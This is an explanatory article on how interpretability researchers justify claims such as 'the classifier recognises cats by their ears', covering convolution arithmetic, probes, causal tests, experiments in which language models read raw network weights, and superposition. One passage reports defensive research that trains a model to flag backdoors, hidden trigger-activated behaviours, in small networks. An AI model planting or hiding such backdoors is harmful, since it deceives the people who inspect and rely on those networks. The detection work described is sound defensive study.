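# From Neural Network Weights to "It Recognises Cats by Their Ears": How Such Claims Are Made and Tested

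## What the weights are and what the sentence about cats claims

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple sums whose constants are set by a training process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to find out what networks learn, points out that the people who design this process decide how a network learns but not what it learns. A classifier may therefore sort photographs very well without anyone, including its makers, knowing how. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how networks produce their results, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that does so by studying their internal computations.

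People usually want a short account of how a network works, such as "It recognises cats by their ears and coloration." To get from the network's numbers to a sentence like this, a researcher has to choose something inside the network to describe, find words for it, trace how the network computes it, and test whether the network's decisions depend on it. The sentence can sound reasonable even if any of these steps went wrong.

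### From pixels to a cat score

A computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has one number for brightness in a greyscale picture, say from 0 for black to 1 for white, and three in a colour picture, for red, green and blue. The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford University course notes, treats the whole network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores.

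The standard design for this job is the convolutional neural network. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, it remains central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformer. A weight is a number, set by training, that determines how strongly one part of the network affects the next. The network's basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. At each position, the network multiplies every pixel under the filter by the weight over it and adds up the products.

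One filter is easy to work by hand. Take three rows of (-1, 0, 1) and lay them over two patches of a greyscale picture:

```
filter          dark left, bright right     uniform grey
-1   0   1          0   0   1               0.5  0.5  0.5
-1   0   1          0   0   1               0.5  0.5  0.5
-1   0   1          0   0   1               0.5  0.5  0.5
```

On the patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, each row gives (-1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows give 3. On the uniform patch, each row gives -0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 0, so the total is 0. Any other uniform brightness also gives 0, because the left and right columns cancel. The filter measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left, so it detects vertical edges. D2L's *Convolutions for Images* runs a smaller filter of the same kind, (1, -1), over a white picture with a black band down the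 middle. The result is 1 along one side of the band, -1 along the other and 0 everywhere else. When the picture is turned on its side, so that its edges are horizontal, the result is 0 everywhere.

After the sum, the network adds a constant called the bias and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a bias of zero, a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives -3 before ReLU and 0 after it, so the network needs a second filter to detect such edges. A filter, its bias and its ReLU together form a neuron, one of the network's built-in computing elements. The number that a neuron, or any other part of the network, produces for a given picture is its activation. A convolutional neuron produces a grid of activations per picture, one for each position of the filter.

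The network can learn the edge detector from examples. The D2L chapter starts with two random weights, compares the filter's output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After ten rounds, one run ends with weights of about 1.04 and -0.93, close to the (1, -1) that produced the desired output. Training a classifier is the same procedure on a far larger scale. Using photographs with class labels, it adjusts all the weights together so that the right class tends to get the highest score, without any instruction to find ears.

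Stacking layers can enable a network to detect ears. The first layer's grids of activations become the input of the second layer, whose filters combine them, and so on. If both layers use 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, an activation in the second layer depends on a 5-by-5 patch of pixels, and activations in deeper layers depend on even larger patches. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Their paper *Zoom In* (2020) describes edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for wheels and floppy ears in the later ones. It explains that a positive weight between two neurons means activity in the earlier one raises the activation of the later one, while a negative weight means it lowers it.

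The last layer computes one number per class, each a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The number for "cat" is the cat score, or logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. For a classifier that only decides between cat and not-cat, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(-score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%.

Each of these operations is simple, but the number of them makes the
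 work difficult. The two-weight filter in *Dive into Deep Learning* fits in a line of text. The small teaching example in *CS231n Assignments Note5* takes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, applies 12 filters, halves the width and height of the resulting grids, and computes scores for 10 classes. With 3-by-3 filters on colour pictures, the filters need 324 weights. The final layer connects 3,072 activations to 10 scores, which takes another 30,720 weights. This network has only one layer of filters, and classifiers in practical use have millions of weights.

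### A precise account and a readable one

Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, described the resulting dilemma in a post called *The Ground Truth Problem*. The network's design and weights already describe precisely what it does, since anyone who carries out the arithmetic gets its exact output for any picture, but no human can read that description. Everyone can read a statement such as "this model classifies cats", but it conveys almost nothing about how the model works. Rumbelow tentatively placed useful explanations somewhere between the two.

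Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made a similar observation from neuroscience. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in less than a hundred lines of code, and students understand those lines. After training, researchers have every weight and can inspect every activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that, beyond pointing at the weights, neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They left open whether an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks would ever be found, and proposed a demanding test for one, which was that engineers should be able to use it to write a good image recogniser without any training. A year later, Olah and colleagues reported that they could read small algorithms off the weights of InceptionV1, so the blanket pessimism of 2019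 is out of date. There is still a gap between having the weights and being able to explain what the network does, and Barez and colleagues warned in November 2026 that it may widen as models grow.

The sentence about ears and coloration sits in the middle of Rumbelow's range, and a reader's reply under the post explains how such a claim can be useful. If a classifier identifies cats by their ears and whiskers, it assumes that something is a cat exactly when it has cat ears and whiskers. That assumption can fail because something else has them, perhaps because somebody wants to trick the system, or because a bad camera angle hides them on a real cat. Anyone planning to rely on the classifier for a serious decision would want to know about both cases beforehand.

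The same reader then raised doubts about this answer. More than one set of conditions may be enough to make a classifier right, so there may be no single list of features to discover. The full conditions may also be so complicated that they themselves need interpreting. And there is a strictly correct but useless answer, which is that the network relies on new pictures statistically resembling its training pictures and on mistakes being as serious as their penalties in training imply. The reader therefore proposed a weaker goal, which is to find conditions that could occur in reality and under which the network does something useful, such as classifying correctly most of the time.

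That comes close to the definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups. By that definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The sentence about cats is then useful because of the predictions it supports. If it is false, those predictions do harm by leading people to guard against the wrong photographs.

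### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "It recognises cats by their ears and coloration" contains at least five claims, and the first four have to hold separately for ears and for coloration. In the list, a unit is the internal quantity being described, which may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.

1. Some unit inside the network carries the information.
2. The unit responds to ears, and not to something that accompanies ears.
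3. The weights compute the unit's activation in a way that fits the description.
4. The cat score depends on the unit.
5. Ears and coloration carry most of the decision over a stated range of images.

Claim 1 is the easiest to support. A researcher records activations for many photographs, with and without visible ears, and trains a small separate program, known as a probe or decoder, to predict from the activations alone whether ears are present. If the probe does better than guessing, the activations contain information about the ears. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that sorts claims about features into six levels by the evidence they need, places this claim at the lowest level. The next level requires a decoder of a stated type to recover the feature almost completely. Even a very good probe proves little about the network, because the raw pixels already contain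 all the information about the ears and the next few layers are unlikely to lose all of it.

To support claim 2, a researcher has to separate features that normally occur together. Cats' ears come with fur, eyes and whiskers, and a unit that responds to any of these will look like an ear detector on ordinary photographs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Even the edge filter above is ambiguous in this way. It gives 0.6 for a faint edge, with the right column 0.2 brighter than the left in all three rows, and also for a single grey speck of brightness 0.6 in the right column of a black patch. The activation alone does not distinguish the two, and a neuron deep in a network combines thousands of such sums. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of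 cars. The evidence for claim 2 therefore has to include pictures of ears without the features that usually accompany them, and pictures of those features without ears.

A unit may pass every such test because it computes something else that happens to agree with "ears" on the test pictures. Testing claim 3 can reveal this, because it involves examining where the unit's activation comes from. Olah and colleagues found a dog-head detector built from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector built from units for wheels and windows. If the strongest positive weights into a supposed ear unit came from a detector of carpet texture, the description would be doubtful however well it had matched the unit's responses to photographs.

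Many explanations have gone further than their evidence on claim 4. A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects, a task where researchers can test separately what information the activations contain and how they affect the answer. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations corresponding to the objects, yet swapping those activations for others no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. Hayne (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, removed groups of neurons from the convolutional classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, and found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes picked out and those whose removal hurt performance.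 Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite similar work on human vision, in which the category of an object could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Establishing claim 4 therefore requires changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the cat score.

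Claim 5 is about quantity, since a cat score may depend on ears but depend more on the background. The word "most" needs a measure and a stated range of images, because a classifier that relies on ears in close-up portraits may rely on something quite different when the cat is asleep in the distance. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that recognising everyday objects is more like playing Go than tic-tac-toe. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but Go seems to need a very large, unknown number, and the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, two features such as ears and coloration may account for much of a classifier's behaviour but will always leave out many smaller influences, and the claim should give some idea of how much those matter.

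Some of these claims imply others. A unit that responds specifically to ears must carry information about ears, and ears cannot account for most of the decision unless the cat score depends on them. The reverse implications mostly fail, so each claim needs its own evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds statements about which things occur together, the middle rung holds statements about what happens when someone changes something, and the top rung holds statements about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up. A successful probe for ears is evidence from the lowest rung, claim 4 belongs on the middle one, and "it called this photograph a cat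 because of the ears" belongs on the top one. Their examples come from language models, but the logic applies to any kind of network.

Showing that a unit matters also does not establish what it does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of components in language models, concludes that a component can be important to behaviour, carry readable information and have effects that researchers can reverse, without this evidence justifying a description of its role. Justifying a description requires an intervention designed to test that particular description. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role. They also ask whether single units are the right thing to describe, which the five claims assume.

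The five claims overlap with the procedure that Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, which has three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. Claim 1 presupposes the decomposition, since there has to be a unit before it can carry anything. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a part, which cover claims 2 and 3, from descriptions of what the part does to later computation, which cover claim 4. They recommend having both. Validation applies to all five claims. Until a description has been validated it is a hypothesis, and they complain that researchers in the field have often presented hypotheses as conclusions. When a hypothesis fails, researchers must revise either the description or the decomposition. Claim 5 has no matching step. It is closest to the review's definition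 of understanding as successful prediction, which is a requirement on the explanation as a whole.

### An invented classifier

Real classifiers are too large to follow with pencil and paper, so it is useful to have a small one with fixed numbers. The following classifier is invented. Its earlier layers reduce each photograph to four activations, and its last layer computes

cat score = 2.0E + 1.5C + 1.0W + 1.0S - 3.0

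The letters stand for four units with provisional descriptions: pointed ears (E), tabby coat (C), whiskers (W) and sofa (S). The -3.0 is the bias, which keeps the score low unless several units are active. One photograph gives these values:

| Unit | Provisional description | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | pointed ears | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | tabby coat | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
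| W | whiskers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| S | sofa | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 4.3, and subtracting 3.0 leaves a cat score of 1.3. From this score, the invented classifier calculates a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(-1.3)), or about 0.786, that the photograph shows a cat.

There are so few numbers here that claim 4 needs no experiment. The formula shows that raising E by 0.1 raises the cat score by 0.2. In a real network, it is much harder to see how the score depends on a unit, because many layers may separate the two. The formula doesn't help with claims 1 to 3, because "pointed ears" is only a label somebody gave E, and the arithmetic would be the same if E responded to triangles. Ears and coat supply 3.2 of the 4.3 points for this one photograph, but claim 5 is about a range of photographs.

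The sentence also matches the units less closely than it first appears to. "Coloration" suggests that the classifier uses cats' colours in general, but unit C, if its description is right, responds to tabby coats and might stay at zero for a black cat. The sentence leaves out the sofa, which adds more to this photograph's score than the whiskers do.

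## What can be read from the weights alone

The most direct way to look for a reason to call unit E in the invented classifier "pointed ears" is to read the weights earlier in the network. This requires no photographs or experiments, and it works well in the first layer.

A first-layer filter for colour pictures has three small grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue, so every weight belongs to a known colour at a known position. The filter can therefore be shown as a tiny image, with the three grids as its red, green and blue values. The edge filter described earlier, repeated in all three grids, becomes a patch that runs from black through grey to white. A 3-by-3 filter with 1 throughout the red grid, -1 throughout the green and 0 throughout the blue becomes a reddish patch. It gives 9 for pure red and 0 for any shade of grey, because grey has equal amounts of red and green,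 which cancel. In both cases, a viewer can guess correctly from the image what the filter detects.

Beyond the first layer, the weights no longer multiply pixels. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, audited weight reading on small classifiers, and one of these, trained to tell cats from dogs, has three layers of filters, a layer of 78 neurons and two class scores. Of its 123,782 trained numbers, 351 multiply pixels and 156 multiply activations on their way to a class score. Another 122,826 connect one unnamed quantity to another. A weight of 0.4 between neuron 7 in one layer and neuron 21 in the next is of little use to someone who doesn't know what either responds to. (Weights between units that already have descriptions are far more informative.)

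If a network contained only weighted sums, a reader could multiply its layers together into one large filter over the pixels. ReLU prevents this because it sets different neurons to zero for different pictures, so the combined filter changes with the picture. A single layer of 78 neurons has up to 2^78, or about 3 × 10^23, combinations of active and inactive neurons.

### Different weights, same classifier

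Different sets of weights can also produce the same classifier. If two neurons in a layer of 100 swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order, so the scores don't change. The 100 neurons have 100! possible orders, about 9 × 10^157, and all of them give the same classifier. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, checked this by reordering the hidden neurons (those between input and output) of small game-playing networks. On 4,096 random inputs, no output changed by more than 0.00001.

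ReLU allows a second kind of change, because max(0, 10x) is always 10 × max(0, x). Suppose unit E in the invented classifier is a ReLU neuron. Multiplying its incoming weights and its bias by 10 raises its activation for the example photograph from 1.0 to 10. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from 2.0 to 0.2, keeps its contribution at 2.0 and the cat score at 1.3. The cat score for every other photograph is also unchanged. But the last layer now has a weight of 0.2 for pointed ears and 1.0 for the sofa, so ranking the four units by weight would put the ears last. The factor can be any positive number and can differ between neurons.

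The size of a single weight therefore shows little about how much a neuron matters, but it can show something about the network's history. Training usually starts from random numbers in a known range and changes them step by step, so the final weights still carry traces of where they started and how far they moved. In Ahmed's audit, these traces were among the things an AI model read most accurately.

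### An audit with cats and dogs

Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. The weights were in plain text, rounded to three decimals, with the formulas for each layer but no names for the dataset or its classes. Ahmed asked each question in a fresh session, where Claude could not run code, use a calculator or try the network on a picture. Ahmed rebuilt the networks from the text and found that rounding had changed their accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points, so the prompts contained working classifiers.

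| Network and training pictures | Test accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 100 hidden neurons | 87.70% | CIFAKE | 30% |
| Cats and dogs, 78 hidden neurons | 87.95% | Cats vs Dogs | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters, 100 hidden neurons | 97.84% | MNIST (digits) | 80% |
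| Fast food, 100 hidden neurons | 54.67% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite pictures, 78 hidden neurons | 99.57% | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

For the two cat-and-dog networks, Claude wrote that the weights did not establish its answer. Its guess for the 100-neuron network was CIFAKE, a collection of real and AI-generated images. In the same reply, it estimated the correlation between red and green in the training photographs at 0.93 to 0.95; the true value is 0.932. It also quoted real weights from the second layer but matched them to the wrong input channels, which undermined part of its argument.

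Claude supported its correct answer for the 78-neuron network with an argument much like the claim about cats' ears. The last filters in this network produce 4-by-4 grids, so each row of a grid covers roughly a quarter of the photograph's height. Claude sampled 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and estimated how much class evidence came from each row. It got about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 from top to bottom, and used this decline to argue for "heads and ears". Ahmed then computed the averages over all 78 neurons and got 0.109, 0.144, 0.107 and 0.092, which peak in the second row rather than declining steadily from the top.

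Even if the decline had been real, it would have been weak support for the claim about ears. It would have shown only where in the picture the evidence lay. The top quarter of a pet photograph can contain ears, a wall or a curtain, so "ears" was a guess based on what pet photographs usually look like.

Ahmed's controls on CIFAR-10 distinguish this kind of guessing from reading the weights. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and its standard order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at outputs 2 to 7. Claude found this division in the weights of the last layer, where seven hidden neurons push the two groups of scores in opposite directions. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions, so it was reading the weights. But it concluded that the groups matched the standard order, and it was wrong about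 all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. Following a wheel detector through the network to output 4 would have prevented that mistake.

In the other control, Ahmed shuffled the values within each array of weights, which destroyed the classifier. Claude detected that the division between vehicles and animals was missing, and Claude's confidence fell to 45%. It did not detect the shuffling, and still wrote that the weights supported "colour natural images".

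Claude made its oddest error on the satellite network, which sorts aerial pictures into six kinds of land cover and is almost never wrong. Claude found a "dark green" feature that favoured output 4. This was correct, since the feature correlates with greenness and responds most to trees, and output 4 is the class "trees". But Claude labelled output 4 "frog" because it had decided that the network classified CIFAR-10 animals, among which a frog is a reasonable choice for something green. It also mistook buildings and roads, whose outputs form a strong pair in the weights, for cats and dogs.

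Claude did better on questions about training. Ahmed had stopped some networks after three updates, and Claude correctly estimated about three. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages stored alongside the weights. With the usual settings, each update keeps 90% of the old average, so a stored value that starts at 1 and has fallen to about 0.729, or 0.9³, suggests three updates. Claude also worked out that the networks for Japanese characters had been trained only on grey pictures, although the prompt described the input as colour. If red, green and blue are always equal, training changes their weights equally, so the weights can differ only by as much as they did at the start. None of the differences exceeded the limit set by the usual starting range. That argument was weaker than Claude thought, because the differences also stayed within the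 limit in two of the fast-food networks, which had been trained on colour photographs.

Ahmed concluded that Claude had combined accurate local arithmetic with expectations about familiar datasets. Claude made a similar distinction in one session, writing that the weights showed which outputs paired up, but that telling the cat output from the dog output relied on CIFAR-10's standard class order.

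The audit has considerable limits. Ahmed tested one model and ran most conditions once. Following some 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be beyond any reader, so the results show what Claude did without tools, not what the weights contain. The evidence that Claude skimmed the middle layers comes partly from its own reports, and Ahmed never asked it to compute the scores for a given input, which would have been a more direct test. The question about cats and dogs also suggested a well-known dataset, which may have encouraged guessing. Still, these limits don't easily explain the results with reordered outputs, where Claude read the structure correctly but got the meanings wrong in the same answer.

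### The case for reading weights

Ahmed was responding to a much more optimistic paper by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, published on 2 November 2026. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network was trained to do from its raw weights alone. Working without tools, Astra was given four networks that each play a simple computer game, and it named all four games. For Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play, it read 17,253 weights and gave its answer with 99% confidence.

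Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit weights. One network steered a simulated car but never got it over an obstacle. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply without tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that they had presented very different methods as one ability, because Astra wrote Python programs for the Qwen edit. Astra could also run Qwen on practice problems. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noted that the edit stopped Qwen from getting stuck in loops and added no mathematical ability. The improvement in score is still real, and Kundu obtained a similar one with Claude by changing different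 weights.

The games are the better comparison with Ahmed's audit, because there Astra had only the weights, though the prompt helped it a great deal. The networks receive a 10-by-10 board, and the prompt named the kinds of object on it, such as "agent", "moving objects" and "obstacles", so each first-layer weight corresponded to a known kind of object in a known square. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn these weights into heat maps of the board, in which a person can spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explained why the maps are so clear. If no object ever appears in a square during training, the weights from that square keep their small starting values, so the first layer records where objects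 appeared.

A photo classifier's filters use the same weights at every position, and a cat can be anywhere in the picture, so the filter weights don't show which places in the picture matter. First-layer filters can show that edges or colours matter, but not whether ears do.

Goworek and colleagues repeated the game experiment and found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave 12 correct answers out of 12. With shuffled weights, both fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games that Takehi and colleagues had not used. In a whack-a-mole game, Astra reliably reconstructed the layout but mostly missed the rules. It found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. The player has to stand still to whack them.

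Weaker models can do some of this too, though single successes don't reliably show how often. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a model small enough to run on a laptop had recognised three of the games. Goworek and colleagues tested the same model 132 times. It was right only 50 times (38%), though this was clearly more often than with shuffled weights.

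Kundu tested networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which, unlike a board, have no visible layout. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, then matched them from memory to published lists of what each byte stores in well-known games. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but could not match them to a list, and all its answers were wrong. In another experiment, Kundu disguised four simple control tasks by padding their networks to the same size, and accidentally chose the size normally used for a task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

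Some networks can be fully understood from their weights, but these were written directly rather than trained. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write a Breakout network from scratch, and Goworek and colleagues repeated this. Goworek and colleagues then gave their network to Claude and to a separate Astra session, both of which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. Each turned it into a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. This was possible because Astra had started with a few rules and translated them into a small number of large weights that work like switches. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

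Building networks from rules is also close to Lillicrap and Kording's test, which is to write a good image recogniser without training. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Guessing would give about 10%, comparing each picture with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same design reached 96.7%. Astra can evidently turn some knowledge of shapes into weights, but the resulting networks are still well short of good recognisers.

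### Models trained to read weights

A model trained specifically to read weights might do it better than Claude and Astra, which are general-purpose models. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asked why researchers don't simply train another network to turn weights into an interpretation.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, first trained a language model of 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of very small networks, of about 2,000 parameters, from their weights and a given input. When the model had to compute a whole block of a network in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%, and they found that a program that ignored the block's weights would do equally well. They then split the calculation into five steps, with ordinary code handling everything between them, and accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. This shows that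 a language model can learn to use weights correctly, but it amounts to running the network in a different way, and someone still has to interpret the result.

They then trained a model to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network has dead neurons or one unusually strong pathway. The goal was to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The networks it was trained on had various harmless oddities but no backdoors. On 100 new networks, half of them with a backdoor, the model caught 94% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks. It did worse on a mixture that included backdoors designed to be hard to find.

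This helps in deciding which networks to inspect, but the answers describe statistical signs of a backdoor and don't identify the trigger or what any neuron detects. Kabra and colleagues call scaling to realistic sizes the main open problem, and even Ahmed's small classifiers are about 60 times larger than their targets.

### Why the photographs matter

Ahmed suggested repeating the audit with Python to find out whether arithmetic was Claude's only difficulty. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind with Astra. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run each network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. Some of the networks were trained on photographs of cats and dogs.

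Astra solved all 448 tasks in which the weights alone determined the right answer, such as finding the highest output a network can produce over a stated range of inputs. It solved 514 (69%) of another 742 tasks, in which the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen, such as new photographs. This difference suggests that arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The 69% is not a fixed limit, since a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

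A description such as "pointed ears" is one of the harder cases. The weights determine how a neuron responds to every possible grid of pixels, and most of those grids look like noise. "It responds to ears" describes only the tiny fraction that are photographs, and it depends on what else tends to appear in them. Someone who has only the weights has to rely on memory for what photographs contain, as Claude did when it mistook trees for a frog. In the invented classifier, we can read from the weights which earlier neurons feed into E, but we need pictures to find out whether E responds to ears.

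## Choosing which internal quantity to describe

A researcher has to decide what counts as a unit before pictures can show what it responds to. This decision is easy to miss in the invented classifier because its four units are given. A layer in a real classifier has hundreds of neurons, and a researcher looking for ears can study them one at a time, add several together into one quantity, or train a second network to suggest combinations. The choice limits what the researcher can find. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped turn the field away from single neurons wrote that the evidence for doing so had been misread.

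### Single neurons

A neuron's activation is

```
a = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn + b)
```

where the x's are the activations it receives, the w's are its incoming weights and b is its bias. Studying neurons requires no extra training, and their incoming and outgoing weights are already there to read.

Another reason to begin with neurons is that ReLU acts on each one separately. If the sums in two neurons are 3 and -2, ReLU outputs 3 and 0, and raising the -2 to -1 changes nothing in any later layer. So each neuron, unlike a mixture of two neurons, has its own threshold below which changes in its sum don't affect later layers.

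MIT CSAIL's *Peering into neural networks* describes an early automated search for the visual concepts that individual neurons pick out in a network trained to recognise scenes. Random combinations of neurons picked out roughly 80% fewer concepts. If individual neurons had no special role in representing concepts, the random combinations should have done about as well. The result is weaker evidence about carefully chosen combinations, since mixing meaningful quantities at random usually produces something meaningless.

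A researcher who looks only at single neurons will miss anything the network represents with several neurons together. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons one at a time and in groups, and found that easily interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", were no more important to a network's performance than confusing ones. A researcher who describes only the easily interpretable neurons can therefore leave out much of what produces the cat score.

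### Directions

A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer:

```
u = v1·a1 + v2·a2 + ... + vn·an
```

A single neuron is the special case in which one of the v's is 1 and the rest are 0. The last layer of the invented classifier computes a direction, 2.0E + 1.5C + 1.0W + 1.0S, and then subtracts 3.0. Neurons in real networks do the same with the activations they receive, then apply ReLU. The main argument for describing directions is that the next layer takes them as its input. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions for their work on InceptionV1, though they often found it more helpful to talk about single neurons.

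A direction can also separate things that a neuron responds to in the same way. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 for both cat faces and car fronts, while neuron B has an activation of 0 for cat faces and 1 for car fronts. Neither neuron identifies cats, but A - B is 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front.

Even a layer of four neurons has infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs a way to choose among them. One way is to train a probe that predicts whether an image shows ears from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The weights define a direction, but, as with any probe, the network may not use that direction.

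A single direction may also be too narrow. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes newer methods that use a few dimensions to represent a rabbit in a vision model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. If networks represent cats in a similar way, a direction for "cat ears" would capture only part of a larger structure that also includes the rest of the head.

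### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known argument against relying on single neurons concerns neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (usually written 4e:55). Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen unit responds strongly. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron detected something cats and cars have in common, writing that it responded to these things and "not some subtle shared feature".

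Neurons with several meanings, called polysemantic neurons, are a serious problem for anyone reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them may stand for any of 25 connections. Even a researcher with a correct list of meanings for both neurons can't tell which of the 25 the network uses.

Olah and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Their evidence was a circuit in which a car detector feeds into a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly seem to detect dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons to save space, and that later layers could recover it.

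A small invented example shows how such storage could work. Suppose each feature activates a different pair of neurons in a group of four. There are six possible pairs, so there is room for six features. If "car" activates neurons 1 and 2, a later neuron can detect it by computing max(0, n1 + n2 - 1). This is 1 for a car and 0 for any other feature on its own, because no other feature activates both neurons. Each of the four neurons responds to three features, so it looks polysemantic when examined alone.

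The scheme fails when certain features appear together. Suppose "dog" activates neurons 1 and 3 and "house" activates neurons 2 and 4. A dog in front of a house then activates all four, and the car detector outputs 1 even though there is no car. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together. It could still let a network represent many more features than it has neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

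If networks pack several features into the same neuron on a large scale, describing neurons one by one would be of little use. The groupings would be close to arbitrary, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats would give no hint that it also responds to cars. Researchers would first have to separate the features that share a neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular tool for undoing it has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

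```
encoder:            f  = max(0, M·a + c)
decoder:            a' = D·f + d
training reduces:   |a - a'|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)
```

Here a is the list of the layer's activations for one picture. The encoder turns it into another list, f, which is usually much longer, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from f. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer and serves as one entry in a dictionary. The numbers in f give the amount of each entry in the picture. M, D, c and d are weights and biases learned in training.

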